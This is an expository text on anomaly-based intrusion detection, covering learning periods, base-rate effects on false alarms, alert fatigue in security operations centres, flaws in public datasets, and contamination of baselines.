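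A detector can also have plenty of time but too few records. In an undated thread on Amazon's support forum, *cloudwatch alarm with sum over 1 day never stops training*, a customer used CloudWatch, Amazon's monitoring service, to track a daily total. After nine days the alarm was still not ready, because the service had only nine numbers to learn from.

Some people log in too rarely for a detector to collect enough records in a reasonable time. *Security teams want to spot unusual AI agent behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026), a Help Net Security article, reports an example from a security leader in healthcare. An authorised user may access the organisation's systems several times in three months and then stay away for six months or a year. This is normal for the job, but a detector that treats a login after a long absence as suspicious will flag it. If this person logs in ten times a year, collecting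 the 99 records needed for even a 1% conformal threshold would take almost ten years.

### Learning periods in current products

Vendors mostly state learning periods in days. Dynatrace, which monitors application performance rather than security, waits a week before it raises alarms about unusual traffic, because it needs a full week of data to learn daily and weekly patterns. Several Microsoft security products wait about as long or somewhat longer. They include Sentinel, which has a listed training period for each type of anomaly; Entra ID Protection, which looks for logins from places too far apart for one person to have travelled between them; and Defender for Cloud Apps, which monitors the use of online services. Microsoft's *How to investigate anomaly detection alerts* gives the learning periods for Defender for Cloud Apps, but since June 2025 the company has been moving that product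 to a detection model that Microsoft updates itself.

| Product | What it learns | Learning period |
|---|---|---|
| Dynatrace | An application's traffic | One week |
| Dynatrace | Response times and error rates | 20% of a week, or about 34 hours |
| Microsoft Defender for Identity | The encryption that users and computers normally use | Five days |
| Microsoft Defender for Identity | Who normally adds members to sensitive groups | Four weeks |
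| Microsoft Defender for Cloud Apps | Where users connect from | Seven days, and again for each new user |
| Microsoft Entra ID Protection | A new user's login habits | 14 days or 10 logins, whichever comes first |
| Microsoft Sentinel | Email activity | Previous 7 days |
| Microsoft Sentinel | Downloads over the company's private network | Previous 14 days |
| Microsoft Sentinel | Failed logins | Previous 21 days |

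These periods match the working week more closely than any target for false alarms. A week of records from a system with 5,000 events a day supports a conformal threshold of about 1 in 35,000, and a week of testing with no false alarms would show that the false alarm rate is below about 1 in 12,000. The accountant logs in only about 30 times a week, so her own records support a threshold of only 1 in 31, and a week without false alarms would show only that her rate is below about 1 in 10. A week may therefore provide enough data for a company-wide baseline but far too little for hers.

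The periods are also too short for monthly patterns. Sentinel's longest training window in the table is the last 21 days, but monthly events are at least 28 days apart. If payroll staff log in far more often on one day each month, the previous payroll day will always have dropped out of the window before the next one, so the detector will compare payroll day with three weeks of ordinary days, however long it has been running.

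Products also differ in how they combine time and volume. Entra ID Protection stops learning after 14 days or 10 logins, whichever comes first, so the healthcare user's learning period could end after one or two logins. This risks false alarms about people with few records. A Microsoft Defender for Identity alert for unusual connections to a company's private network instead required both time and volume. As Microsoft's *Other security alerts* described it in 2024, the alert needed 30 days and at least five connections by the same user in the last 30 days. It would therefore never protect somebody who connects three times a month.

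### Ways to shorten the wait

The easiest way to get enough data is to use existing records. *UEBA initial baseline* (2021), a thread on a forum for users of the security product LogPoint, reports that the company recommends a learning period of 30 days, but that the product can shorten this by analysing older logs. This works only if the old logs contain the details that the detector needs. It also means that nobody can watch the system closely while the baseline data is being collected, so an intrusion that went unnoticed at the time becomes part of what the detector treats as normal.

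A vendor can also supply a *template*, a ready-made baseline built by trying out a program's features in a laboratory. Hofmeyr and colleagues note that a template can include legitimate features that people seldom use, which would otherwise cause false alarms. But misuse of those features then goes undetected. Somayaji gives the example of a user who never asks for detailed file listings. A profile learned on that person's computer would flag such a request, while a template that covers every option would let it pass. An attacker can also buy the same product and practise against its template, which is harder with a baseline that differs at each site.

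Records from a similar system reflect real use, but similar systems can behave quite differently. Hofmeyr and colleagues recorded the same printing program, under the same operating system, at MIT and the University of New Mexico. For one sequence length, the two databases shared only 141 sequences, which was 40% of New Mexico's database and 29% of MIT's. If New Mexico had used MIT's database, 60% of its own normal sequences would have been missing from it, although these may have been the rarer ones. Both databases still exposed the one printing attack in the test, in almost the same way.

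Somayaji's results suggest that the software version matters a great deal. He compared profiles of the same programs on different computers, dividing the number of patterns that two profiles shared by the number that appeared in either. The average was between 0.73 and 0.79 for three computers running the same version of Linux, but only about 0.45 when he compared any of them with a fourth running a newer version. A detector that uses another system's records therefore raises false alarms where the systems differ, and misses behaviour that is normal on the other system but unusual on its own.

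For a new employee, a detector can use colleagues' behaviour as the baseline. Microsoft's 2024 guide *Advanced threat detection with User and Entity Behavior Analytics* describes how Sentinel ranks a user's 20 closest peers by shared security groups and mailing lists, giving more weight to small groups. An analyst can then search for failed logins from a country that is new for the user and uncommon among those peers. If the accountant had joined last week, 20 colleagues with similar habits would supply about 600 logins a week instead of her 30.

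Those 600 logins provide less information than 600 independent ones would, since colleagues share deadlines and office hours. The main drawback of using colleagues' logins is that a thief can use her account unnoticed in any way that is normal for the accounts department. If half her colleagues travel to Singapore, a login from there will look ordinary even if she has never left the country. An employee with a unique job also has no real peers whose logins could be used.

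Another option is to start with a loose threshold, one that tolerates large departures, and tighten it as records accumulate. Its cost is easy to calculate for the user in the previous section who logged in 10, 12, 9, 11 and 8 times on five days. Suppose that daily logins are independent and follow a bell curve, and that the team will accept a false alarm on one day in 1,000. After *n* days the upper limit should be

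mean + *t* × *s* × √(1 + 1/*n*).

Here *s* is the standard deviation calculated with *n* − 1 in place of *n*, and *t* comes from Student's *t*-distribution, which allows for the error in estimating the spread from few records. After five days *t* is 7.17 and the limit is about 22 logins, so a thief could add a dozen logins to the user's usual ten without raising an alarm. If the mean and spread stay the same, then after 30 days *t* is 3.40 and the limit is about 15, so the thief could add only five.

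pH made early mistakes cheaper by changing the response instead of the threshold. It delayed a program's system calls, doubling the delay with each additional recent anomaly, so an isolated false alarm hardly slowed anything down. The weakness is that some attacks need very few unusual calls. Somayaji notes that an attacker who takes over a program by overflowing its memory may need just one, to start a different program. For this reason pH also had a much longer delay, two days by default, for starting new programs, but in most of his tests he set it to apply only after a large cluster of anomalies, to avoid disrupting users.

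Written rules need no learning period, so most alerts in Defender for Identity have none. One alert goes off when anyone logs in to a decoy account that no employee has reason to use, and another when someone presents a login ticket for an account that doesn't exist. A security team can use such rules from the first day and turn on the learned alerts as their baselines gather enough data. Until then, the team has little protection against attacks that break no rule, such as a thief logging in with the accountant's correct password at 3:40 in the morning. A rule against logins between midnight and six would catch the thief, but it would also flag everyone on the night shift.

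## Why do accurate detectors still raise mostly false alarms?

A security team can collect a good baseline, choose a strict threshold and still find that nearly all its alarms are false. This happens when the *base rate*, the share of all events that are harmful, is very low. Suppose thieves make 10 of a company's 1,000,000 logins, and a detector raises an alarm on all 10 and on 1% of the harmless logins. It classifies 99% of logins correctly but raises about 10,000 false alarms, so only about one alarm in 1,000 is real. Accuracy is a poor guide because a detector that never raised an alarm would classify 99.999% of the logins correctly.

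### Bayes' rule applied to alarms

Bayes' rule gives the chance that an alarm is real:

P(*I* | *A*) = P(*I*) × P(*A* | *I*) / [P(*I*) × P(*A* | *I*) + P(not *I*) × P(*A* | not *I*)].

Here *I* means an event belongs to an intrusion, *A* means the detector raises an alarm on it, and the vertical bar means "given". P(*I*) is the base rate, and P(not *I*) is one minus the base rate. P(*A* | *I*) is the detection rate, and P(*A* | not *I*) is the false alarm rate. The top of the fraction is the share of all events that raise real alarms, and the bottom is the share that raise any alarm, real or false.

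Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, applied the rule to an imaginary site with a few dozen computers and users. The site produces 1,000,000 log records a day and suffers two intrusions a day, each of which affects ten records. Intrusions therefore account for 20 records in a million, a base rate of 2 in 100,000. If the detector catches every intrusion and has a false alarm rate of 1 in 100,000, then

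P(*I* | *A*) = 0.00002 × 1 / (0.00002 × 1 + 0.99998 × 0.00001) ≈ 0.67,

so about two thirds of alarms are real. In a longer version published in 2000, *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson treated every ten records as one event. The site then has 100,000 events a day, two of them intrusions, and the result is easy to check by counting.

| False alarm rate | False alarms a day | Alarms that are real, if the detector catches every intrusion | Alarms that are real, if it catches 70% |
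|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 | 67% | 58% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10 | 17% | 12% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 100 | 2% | 1.4% |
| 1 in 100 | 1,000 | 0.2% | 0.14% |

These percentages change little if the detector misses 30% of intrusions, but a lot if its false alarm rate rises tenfold. Axelsson therefore called the false alarm rate the limiting factor in intrusion detection. Practitioners who complain of "99% false positives" usually mean that 99% of their alarms are false, which can happen even when the detector flags only one in 1,000 harmless events.

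Axelsson's figure of two intrusions a day was a guess, and the right figure depends on what the detector is for. If signatures already catch the known attacks, an anomaly detector only needs to find new ones. Heberlein (2007), in *Statistical Problems with Statistical-based Intrusion Detection*, imagined a department with 200 workstations that faces about four new attacks a year. Each workstation makes about 5 million system calls a day, so the base rate is roughly 1 in 90 billion. To catch 85% of these attacks with no more than 999 false alarms for each true one, the department would need a false alarm rate of about 1 in 100 million, which Heberlein considered probably unrealistic.

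That rate comes to about nine false alarms a day for the whole department, whereas Somayaji's pH recorded about 12 anomalies a day on a single home computer.

Axelsson also compared published results with his target false alarm rate of 1 in 100,000. The statistical anomaly detectors he found had rates at least ten times that target. Two methods that learned the system calls of individual Unix programs came close, though only on one selection of data. More than two decades later, *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) still describes the base rate as a primary cause of overload among security staff.

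### How gaps in the baseline limit the threshold

If a detector flags every kind of event missing from its baseline, its false alarm rate cannot be lower than the share of harmless events that are of those kinds. A team can estimate this share from the number of kinds of event it has seen only once. Suppose one in 1,000 harmless events at Axelsson's site is of an unfamiliar kind, and the detector flags them all. At most 2% of alarms can then be real, however well the detector handles everything else.

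Raising the threshold may not increase the share of alarms that are real. If attacks and unfamiliar harmless events get similar scores, a threshold that removes half the false alarms also removes half the real ones. A site with 100 false alarms and two real ones a day would then have 50 false alarms and one real one, and about 2% of its alarms would still be real.

If attacks tend to score higher than harmless events, raising the threshold makes a larger share of alarms real, but the detector misses more attacks. Suppose both sets of scores follow bell curves with the same spread, and the average attack scores four standard deviations above the average harmless event. With a false alarm rate of 1 in 1,000, the detector catches 82% of attacks, and 1.6% of its alarms are real. Raising the threshold until the false alarm rate is 1 in 100,000 makes 44% of alarms real, but the detector then catches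 only 40% of attacks.

### What false alarms do to security teams

Most large organisations send their alarms to a security operations centre, where analysts decide which ones to investigate. *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) measured the workload at one such centre, which protects a supercomputing facility at the University of Illinois. Between December 2020 and July 2022, its network monitoring produced 14.4 million alerts. Successful attacks caused 1,114 of them, or about 1 in 13,000, and failed attacks caused another 27%. At least 49% were "benign triggers", in which a detection rule worked as intended but the activity had a legitimate explanation, such as a security test by a hired company. The researchers could not explain the rest.

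The centre automatically blocked the sources of 45% of the alerts, which left about 13,800 a day for a team of nine. At five minutes each, these would take about 1,150 hours a day, so the team could not check most of them individually. The alerts also missed some attacks. Of 11 that succeeded between 2018 and 2022, four set off no relevant network alert.

These alerts came mainly from written rules, and most of the evidence on how analysts cope also concerns rule-based tools. *99% False Positives* (Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic, 2022) surveyed 20 practitioners, of whom 14 agreed that their tools often produced false positives, 12 found the number of alerts overwhelming, and only two said they used tools based on machine learning. The researchers also interviewed 21 practitioners from seven centres. The 99% in the title is one analyst's estimate, and the researchers concluded that most of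 these false positives were benign triggers. One centre's customer sold a folding "drop table", and every sale set off an alarm for a database attack because "drop table" is also a database command.

That distinction may explain why a 2019 study by Kokulu and colleagues found that analysts did not see false positives as a major problem. Analysts may not blame a tool for an alarm that correctly matched its rule, but they still have to check it. Anomaly detectors create the same work when they flag legitimate changes. One of Alahmadi and colleagues' interviewees described a flood of unusual network traffic that the networking team at the next desks could not explain. It came from a new security tool that nobody had told the analysts about.

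An alarm from an anomaly detector can also take longer to check than one from a signature detector. Heberlein points out that a signature alarm can identify the attack, the weakness it exploits and the software update that fixes it. An anomaly alarm indicates only that something was unusual, and the analyst may need detailed knowledge of the program involved to find out why. This leaves less time for installing updates or closing old accounts, so a detector with enough false alarms could make a site less secure.

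Analysts make mistakes even with a manageable number of alarms. In *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026) gave 12 full-time analysts six real cases from their own centre and 30 minutes to judge them. The analysts got 60 of the 72 decisions right, but could correctly explain the cause in only 22 of those. Two cases were real attacks, and 5 of the 24 decisions on these were wrong or missing. Three analysts failed to recognise an infected machine trying to contact its controller.

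Real attacks made up a third of the cases in this exercise, a much larger share than analysts see at work. *Cry Wolf* (2020), which introduced a platform for experiments on analysts, cites research showing that people perform worse when real events are rare and false alarms are common. In 2000, Axelsson found no such experiments in computer security, but studies of power stations and factories suggested that most operators stop trusting an alarm well before half of its warnings are false.

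Teams also respond by silencing alarms. In *The Exclusion Ratchet*, Dhananjeyan and U (2026) studied nine years of changes to SigmaHQ, a public collection of detection rules. Maintainers added exceptions for harmless activity 1,642 times and withdrew them 304 times, and an estimated 87% of exceptions were still in force three years later. Each exception may have been sensible when it was written, but 64% of those that exempted a program or file by its location or name would also exempt an attacker who chose a suitable filename.

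### Counting sessions or incidents instead of events

One reply to Axelsson is that security teams care about intrusions, so they should count those rather than log records. If a detector classifies whole sessions instead of single records, there are fewer harmless cases for each attack, so the base rate of attacks is higher.

Changing the unit a detector classifies does not by itself increase the share of its alarms that are real. Heberlein compares a detector that classifies program runs, with a false alarm rate of 1 in 1,000, to one that classifies system calls, with a rate of 1 in 100,000. Each detects 85% of attacks, and one program run in 50,000 is an attack. The second detector's false alarm rate is 100 times lower, but each run contains 200 system calls, any of which can trigger a false alarm. As a result, only 0.8% of its alarms are real, compared with 1.7% for the first. If the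 second detector's false alarms are independent, reporting its results by run leaves the 0.8% almost unchanged, because the base rate and the false alarm rate both rise about 200-fold.

Grouping alerts saves work when many of them have the same cause. The 1,114 real alerts at the Illinois centre came from three attacks, and 1,101 of them came from one, in which an intruder broke into a database server and used it to scan other machines. The server set off 1,100 alerts in a four-hour window, while the average machine set off 0.14, with a standard deviation of 12.65. An analyst could deal with the server's alerts as one incident.

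Of the other two attacks, one produced 12 alerts and the other produced one. A threshold of about 38 alerts, three standard deviations above the average, would have missed both. Grouping also could not help detect the initial break-in at the database server, which raised no alerts.

### Combining weak signals

Grouping events lets a detector require several anomalous events before it raises an alarm. Suppose each session at Axelsson's site contains ten records, and 1% of records look anomalous in harmless sessions, compared with 50% in intrusions. If the records are independent and the detector requires at least four anomalous records, it catches 83% of intrusions and flags only about one harmless session in 500,000. Nearly 90% of its alarms are then real, even though each record is weak evidence.

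Now suppose that one harmless session in 1,000 is an unfamiliar job in which every record looks anomalous. The false alarm rate per record rises only from 1% to 1.1%, but the share of alarms that are real falls to 1.6%. Several signals provide little more evidence than one if they all come from the same gap in the baseline.

Uetz, Bönninghausen and colleagues (2026), in *Can Risk-Based Alerting Mitigate Cybersecurity Alert Fatigue?*, tested the idea on eight collections of alerts. They ranked alerts by a weighted average of five signals:

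- the severity that the rule's author had assigned
- the number of alerts on the same machine at about the same time
- the number of different kinds of alert on that machine
- the rarity of the alert
- the irregularity of its timing

For a fair test, the weights for each collection were based on the other seven. On average, the combined score ranked a randomly chosen real alert above a randomly chosen false one 92% of the time, compared with 72% for severity alone.

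One collection of 9,186 alerts contained 44 real ones. An analyst who reviewed only the top-ranked 10% would find 43 of them, compared with about 29 if the alerts were ranked by severity. This is much less work than reviewing every alert, but about 95% of the reviewed alerts would still be false.

Results in live use could be worse. Only one of the eight collections contained the ordinary activity of a real company, and the share of real alerts in each ranged from about 0.5% to 98%, far higher than at the Illinois centre. The best version also used alerts that came after the one it was ranking, so it could not rank an alert as soon as it arrived. When it used only earlier alerts, the 92% fell to 75%.

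Rarity, the signal closest to anomaly detection, did no better than chance on its own. Yang and colleagues had more success with a related measure, which placed all three of their later attacks among the most unusual cases. But it added up the rarity of every different kind of alert on a machine in a day, so a greater variety of alerts also raised the score, and variety was the best single signal in Uetz and colleagues' tests. Three attacks are also too few to establish whether rarity helps.

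Ranking alerts does not improve the detectors that produce them. *Ruling the Unruly* (2025) repeats the criticism that machine-learning tools for processing existing alerts are "end of pipe" solutions, and identifies unspecific rules as a source of needless work.

### Passing alarms to a second stage

In *staged detection*, a fast first stage that uses few resources examines every event and passes the suspicious ones to a second stage that is slower or uses more resources. The second stage may be another detector or a person. Suppose each stage catches 90% of intrusions and has a false alarm rate of 1%. At Axelsson's site, the first stage examines 100,000 events a day and passes on about 1,000 harmless ones and an average of 1.8 intrusions. If the second stage's errors are independent of the first's, it flags about 10 of those harmless events and an average of 1.62 intrusions. The share of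 alarms that are real rises from 0.18% with one stage to 14% with two.

The gain depends on the second stage's false alarm rate among events that the first has already flagged, which may be much higher than its rate among all events. If both stages have an overall false alarm rate *f*, and *r* is the correlation between their false alarms, that rate is

*f* + *r*(1 − *f*).

Even a small correlation removes most of the benefit.

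| Correlation between the stages' false alarms | Harmless events that the second stage also flags | False alarms a day | Alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 10 | 14% |
| 0.1 | 10.9% | 109 | 1.5% |
| 0.5 | 50.5% | 505 | 0.3% |
| 1 | 100% | 1,000 | 0.16% |

In the last row, the second stage makes the results slightly worse because it removes some real alarms and no false ones. A second stage cannot recover an intrusion that the first stage missed, so the first stage usually needs a loose threshold.

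A filtering stage also has to remove nearly all the false alerts before a substantial share of those left are real. Automatic blocking at the Illinois centre removed 45% of alerts, but even if none of those were real, the share of real alerts would rise only from about 1 in 13,000 to 1 in 7,000. Reaching 1 in 10 would require removing 99.9% of the false alerts and no real ones.

Two stages are more likely to make different mistakes if they use different information. In Moosmann and colleagues' exercise, one false alarm came from a scheduled scan for security weaknesses, which looked like an attacker's scan. All 12 analysts correctly dismissed it, and 8 explained why, using the scanner's identifier and the centre's database of its own equipment. A second detector trained on the same network records would not have had that information, and if those records contained no scheduled scans, both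 detectors would have raised the same false alarm.

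## What makes baseline data representative?

Records are *representative* if they contain the kinds of normal activity a detector will process in use, in about the same proportions. For the accountant's employer, the records should cover its own computers, current staff and software, and annual duties. They should also come from ordinary working conditions, including equipment failures and typing mistakes.

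| Fault in the records | Example | Result |
|---|---|---|
| They describe another system | Head office uses a branch office's records | False alarms about programs that only head office uses, and missed misuse of programs that only the branch needs |
| They are out of date | Half the records come from staff who have left | Missed logins by a thief in a country where only former staff worked |
| They omit a rare duty | No audit took place in the learning period | False alarms during the audit |
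| They come from artificial conditions | A test laboratory has no faulty equipment | False alarms when equipment fails |
| They include harmful activity | One machine was already infected | Missed attacks of the same kind |

The proportions of different events in the baseline matter too, because many detectors set their threshold at a percentile of the baseline scores. Suppose overnight jobs get the highest scores but make up only 1% of the records, because the team mostly recorded during office hours. A threshold at the 99th percentile then falls just below the scores of these jobs. If they make up 10% of events in live use, the false alarm rate will be about 10% instead of the intended 1%, even though the baseline contains every kind of job.

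### Nine assumptions in early research

Researchers have often assumed that their data is representative. In their 2006 critique, Gates and Taylor identified nine assumptions in published work on anomaly detection. Three of them concern training data, the records a detector learns from.

| About attacks | About training data | About practical use |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks are anomalous | Attack-free data is available | False alarm rates above 1% are acceptable |
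| Attacks are rare | Simulated data is representative | "Malicious" means the same at every site |
| Anomalous activity is malicious | Network traffic is static | Administrators can interpret anomalies |

The scans at Berkeley contradict the assumption that attacks are rare, and Axelsson's arithmetic shows why a false alarm rate of 1% is usually too high. The assumption that traffic is static was mostly implicit. Researchers knew that traffic changes, but the papers Gates and Taylor reviewed did not explain how to retrain a detector when it does.

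Gates and Taylor also cite two results that suggest how much a detector's performance depends on its data. In 2003 Barbará and colleagues tested a detector that groups similar connections. On one day of training data, it detected 99% of attacks with a false alarm rate of 4%. On separate test data, it detected 99.9%, but the false alarm rate rose to 14%. The researchers had also lowered the threshold from 8.5 to 7.0, the value that worked best on the test data, which may explain part of the increase. Gates and Taylor could not determine the unit of the 14% figure.

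*Learning Rules for Anomaly Detection of Hostile Network Traffic* (Mahoney and Chan, 2003) describes LERAD, a detector that learns rules such as "requests to the web server begin with GET or POST" and raises an alarm when traffic breaks them. With a limit of ten false alarms a day, LERAD detected 64% of attacks in simulated traffic but only 40% in traffic from a real university server.

The small number of real attacks weakens this comparison. The 64% is an average of 95.2 out of 148 simulated attacks over five runs, and the 40% is an average of 2.4 out of 6 real ones. A detector that catches 64% of attacks in the long run would catch no more than two out of six about one time in eight. The scoring was also stricter for the real traffic. LERAD had to identify a packet or session that belonged to the attack, while in the simulation it only had to name the right target within 60 seconds of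 the attack. Repeated attacks by the same worm counted as one attack in the real traffic but not in the simulation.

Mahoney and Chan also thought that about half of the detections in the simulated traffic were due to flaws in the simulation. Without those detections, the rate would be about 32%, which is lower than the rate in the real traffic. A security team therefore can't use the two headline figures to estimate how much worse a detector will perform outside the laboratory.

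### Simulated traffic in the DARPA tests

The simulated traffic in both results came from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology's Lincoln Laboratory, which produced public test data in 1998 and 1999 for the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA). Lippmann, Haines and colleagues report in *The 1999 DARPA Off-Line Intrusion Detection Evaluation* (2000) that the laboratory generated traffic similar to that of a government site with hundreds of users, and launched more than 200 attacks of 58 types. Simulation let the laboratory publish complete records without exposing anyone's emails or passwords. It also meant researchers knew exactly which events were attacks.

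McHugh, in *Testing Intrusion Detection Systems* (2000), objected that the laboratory had published no evidence that the background traffic would cause as many false alarms as real traffic. Real networks carry a lot of odd but harmless data, such as malformed packets and sudden floods from badly written software, and McHugh found no sign that the simulation included it. The 1998 training data also contained labelled attacks, which made it doubtful as a baseline of normal activity. The 1999 data included two training weeks without attacks.

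The volume of traffic seemed too low as well. McHugh checked four days of the 1998 data and found average rates between about 9 and 51 kilobits per second, while a university building with about 100 workstations averaged about 500. He expected false alarms to rise in proportion to traffic if the mix of traffic stayed the same. On that assumption, a detector that raised ten false alarms a day in the simulation would raise between about 100 and 570 a day in that building.

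*An Analysis of the 1999 DARPA/Lincoln Laboratory Evaluation Data* (Mahoney and Chan, 2003) illustrates the problem of unrepresentative baseline data with a detector that should not have worked. The program examines one byte of each packet that opens a connection. It records which of the 256 possible values occur during training, then raises an alarm at any other value. The best version examined the third of the four numbers in the sender's internet address. It detected 79 of 177 attacks (45%), with 43 false alarms. In the original evaluation, the best four of 18 systems detected between 40% and 55% of the attacks they were designed to find.

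The program succeeded because only 29 outside addresses opened connections in the simulated training traffic, so an attacker's address was usually new. New addresses are common on a public web server. Mahoney and Chan counted 24,924 addresses on the university server, and more than half of them first appeared in the second half of the records. When they mixed real traffic into the simulation, the same program detected no attacks and raised no alarms.

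Each packet also carries a counter that limits how far it can travel, and in many attacks this counter was one lower than in normal traffic. Mahoney and Chan believed the difference arose because the laboratory had generated attacks and normal traffic on different machines. A detector that used the counter could appear to recognise attacks when it was recognising the machine that produced them.

Mixing real traffic into the simulated traffic is a better test than comparing LERAD's 64% with its 40%, because the attacks and the scoring stay the same. A version of LERAD adapted for the mixed data detected 87 attacks in the simulated traffic and 30 in the mixture. Mahoney and Chan judged that 56% of the 87 detections had a plausible explanation, such as an unusual command sent to a server, compared with 83% of the 30. The original report shows that mixing in real traffic lowered detection rates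 for LERAD and most of the other detectors, although Gates and Taylor say it raised them.

The choice of features affected how much performance each detector lost. SPADE, another detector in the study, found six attacks in the simulated traffic when it used the sender's address, but only one or two in the mixtures. In its default mode, which ignores that address, it found eight in the simulation and seven to nine in the mixtures.

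LERAD holds back the last 10% of its training data and discards any rule that this data breaks. It discarded 10% to 20% of its rules with simulated traffic, but about half with the mixture of simulated and real traffic, so many regularities in the simulation were absent from the real network. The real traffic came from a single server, and other networks might differ from the simulation in other ways.

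### Errors in a newer public dataset

Researchers later moved to newer collections, including CICIDS2017 from the Canadian Institute for Cybersecurity. It summarises simulated traffic as *flows*, each of which should represent one network connection. Engelen, Rimmer and Joosen found in *Troubleshooting an Intrusion Detection Dataset* (2021) that 25.9% of the flows were meaningless fragments.

The fragments came from a mistake in the software that divided the traffic into flows. A connection normally closes only after both computers have signalled that they have finished sending, but the software ended each flow at the first signal and recorded the remaining packets as a new flow. Correcting this and a related error reduced the number of harmless flows from about 2.27 million to 1.82 million. An anomaly detector trained on the original records would have learned the fragments as a common kind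 of normal traffic.

Many labels were wrong too. The dataset's creators labelled every flow between an attacker and a victim during a certain period as an attack, whether or not it contained one. Engelen and colleagues corrected the flows and removed those in which the attacker sent no data, which left only 151 of the 1,507 flows labelled as password guessing on a website.

Engelen and colleagues trained a classifier on labelled examples of harmless traffic and of each attack. Its overall accuracy was 99% both before and after these errors were corrected, but its F1 score for traffic from infected machines rose from 0.60 to 0.99. In the original data, the classifier had learned to recognise failed connections, because about two thirds of these machines' attempts to reach their controller had been rejected. Harmless traffic and a few very common attacks made up most of the dataset, so this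 mistake had little effect on overall accuracy.

The way researchers divide a dataset can also make results look better than they are. An attack such as password guessing produces thousands of nearly identical flows, so if researchers divide the flows at random, the detector is tested on near copies of flows it trained on. *An Empirical Evaluation of Validation Practices for Machine Learning-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (Campos, 2026) compared random division with a stricter method that keeps each attack campaign entirely in either the training data or the test data. On CICIDS2017, the best F1 score was 0.997 with random division and 0.596 with the stricter method. On a corrected version of the dataset, the stricter method gave 0.949, so faulty records probably caused much of the drop.

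Gates and Taylor called for a shared collection of real traffic that researchers would label together and update every year. Twenty years later, the four datasets that Campos chose because they are widely used are all based on traffic from 2018 or earlier.

### Training on one network and testing on another

A company that buys a trained detector needs it to work on the company's own network. Campos tested whether detectors work across networks by training classifiers on CICIDS2017 and testing them on its 2018 successor, then doing the reverse. The two datasets contain similar attacks, mostly from the same tools, but their simulated networks differ. The published results imply the following rates for three classifiers that combine many decision trees.

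| Classifier | Detection rate, 2017 to 2018 | False alarm rate, 2017 to 2018 | Detection rate, 2018 to 2017 | False alarm rate, 2018 to 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdaBoost | 37% | 7% | 63% | 32% |
| Random forest | 68% | 11% | 40% | 9% |
| XGBoost | 24% | 0.1% | 30% | 21% |

XGBoost flagged about one harmless flow in 1,000 on one network and one in five on the other. The random forest had similar false alarm rates in both directions, but 90% of its alarms were real in the 2018 data and only 54% in the 2017 data. Most of that difference arose because attacks made up about 58% of the 2018 test data and 20% of the 2017 test data. The 90% and 54% figures are poor guides to how many alarms would be real on a live network, where attacks are far rarer.

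*Assessing Generalisation Capability of Machine Learning Models for Intrusion Detection* (2026) also reports a large drop in accuracy. A random forest was 95% accurate on one dataset and 99.8% accurate on another when the training and test data came from the same source, but less than 40% accurate when they came from different sources.

In *Cross-Domain Generalization Failure in Lightweight Intrusion Detection Models for IIoT Networks*, Hakim, Uddin and Anich (2026) investigated why detectors for industrial networks perform badly on other networks. They trained four small models on one network's data and tested them on data from two others. Earlier research had shown that a classifier can appear accurate by memorising port numbers, which indicate the service a connection uses, so they replaced the exact numbers with four broad categories. The two best models then relied mainly on these categories.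 The most influential category was 96 times as common in attacks on the first network as in attacks on the second, and 435 times as common as in attacks on the third.

All these detectors learned from labelled attacks as well as harmless traffic, so differences in the attacks explain part of the loss. In Campos's experiments, a random forest trained on the 2017 data had an F1 score of 0.776 on the 2018 data. The best classifier trained on the 2018 data scored 0.767 when Campos held out whole attack campaigns. In that case, moving to a different network apparently added little to the difficulty of recognising unfamiliar attacks.

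The most direct evidence about anomaly detection comes from a 2022 study by Verkerken and colleagues, who tested four methods that do not need labelled attacks. Campos reports that these methods did well within each of the two datasets but worse when moved from one to the other. A team that moves a detector to a new network will therefore probably need to rebuild the baseline with local records.

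### Intruders in the learning period

Nobody can be sure that local records are free of attacks. Harmful activity in the records is called *contamination*. It can be accidental, as when an intruder is already active before the detector starts learning, or an attacker can cause it on purpose.

A longer learning period can capture more normal activity, but it is also more likely to include attacks. Heberlein's hypothetical department faces only about four new attacks a year. If they arrive at random, a 30-day learning period has a 28% chance of including at least one, and a 90-day period has a 63% chance. At Axelsson's hypothetical site, which has two intrusions a day, 30 days of records would contain about 60.

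Mahoney and Chan encountered this problem on the university server. They trained LERAD on each week's traffic and tested it on the next week's, but most of the training weeks contained known attacks. Two worms, Code Red II and Nimda, appeared over several weeks. One computer inside the university was apparently infected with both for three days and probed the server about once an hour.

A single attack in the training data can change what LERAD learns. One of its rules was that a web request should name the server it is addressed to. The Nimda worm's requests broke this rule by using a generic name instead. If Nimda appears early in the training data, LERAD adds the generic name to the allowed values, and the rule no longer flags Nimda. If Nimda first appears in the last 10% of the training data, LERAD discards the whole rule and may then also miss Scalper, a different worm that broke the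 same rule.

### Ways to check a baseline

*Cleaning* means removing harmful activity from the records before training. Mahoney and Chan searched ten weeks of traffic with Snort, a signature detector, using signatures written after the traffic was recorded. Snort found 4 of the 19 attacks they eventually identified. They found the other 15 by sorting the packets and looking up the odd ones in a search engine. Both methods may have missed other attacks.

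Cleaning by hand is also slow. Taylor, who had earlier helped build a network detector called NATE, reported that removing scans from its training data took a great deal of work. A team that saves time by deleting everything unusual will also delete records of rare but legitimate duties, and the detector will raise false alarms when those duties recur.

Barbará and colleagues automated the work by keeping only connections that fitted patterns common to three different days. They assumed that normal activity would recur on all three days and that attacks would not. But the infected university computer probed the server every hour for three days, so the method would keep its probes as normal activity. It would also wrongly remove a monthly payroll run, which happens on only one day.

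*Robust statistics*, such as the median, limit the effect of contamination without identifying it. For the user who normally logged in about 10 times a day, one very busy day barely raised the median-based limit. But suppose an intruder stays for four days and brings the daily totals to 29, 30, 31 and 32. If the baseline includes these days and the five ordinary ones, the limit is about 36, so none of the intruder's days would raise an alarm. The method works when an intrusion is brief compared with the learning period, but a team unaware of the intrusion can't tell how long it lasted.

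*Comparison with peers* can reveal an intruder who was present throughout the baseline period. The infected university computer would probably have stood out from its neighbours, which had no reason to probe the server every hour. But if a worm has infected most of the computers, its behaviour looks typical and may make a clean computer look odd. The comparison also can't show that a difference is harmful.

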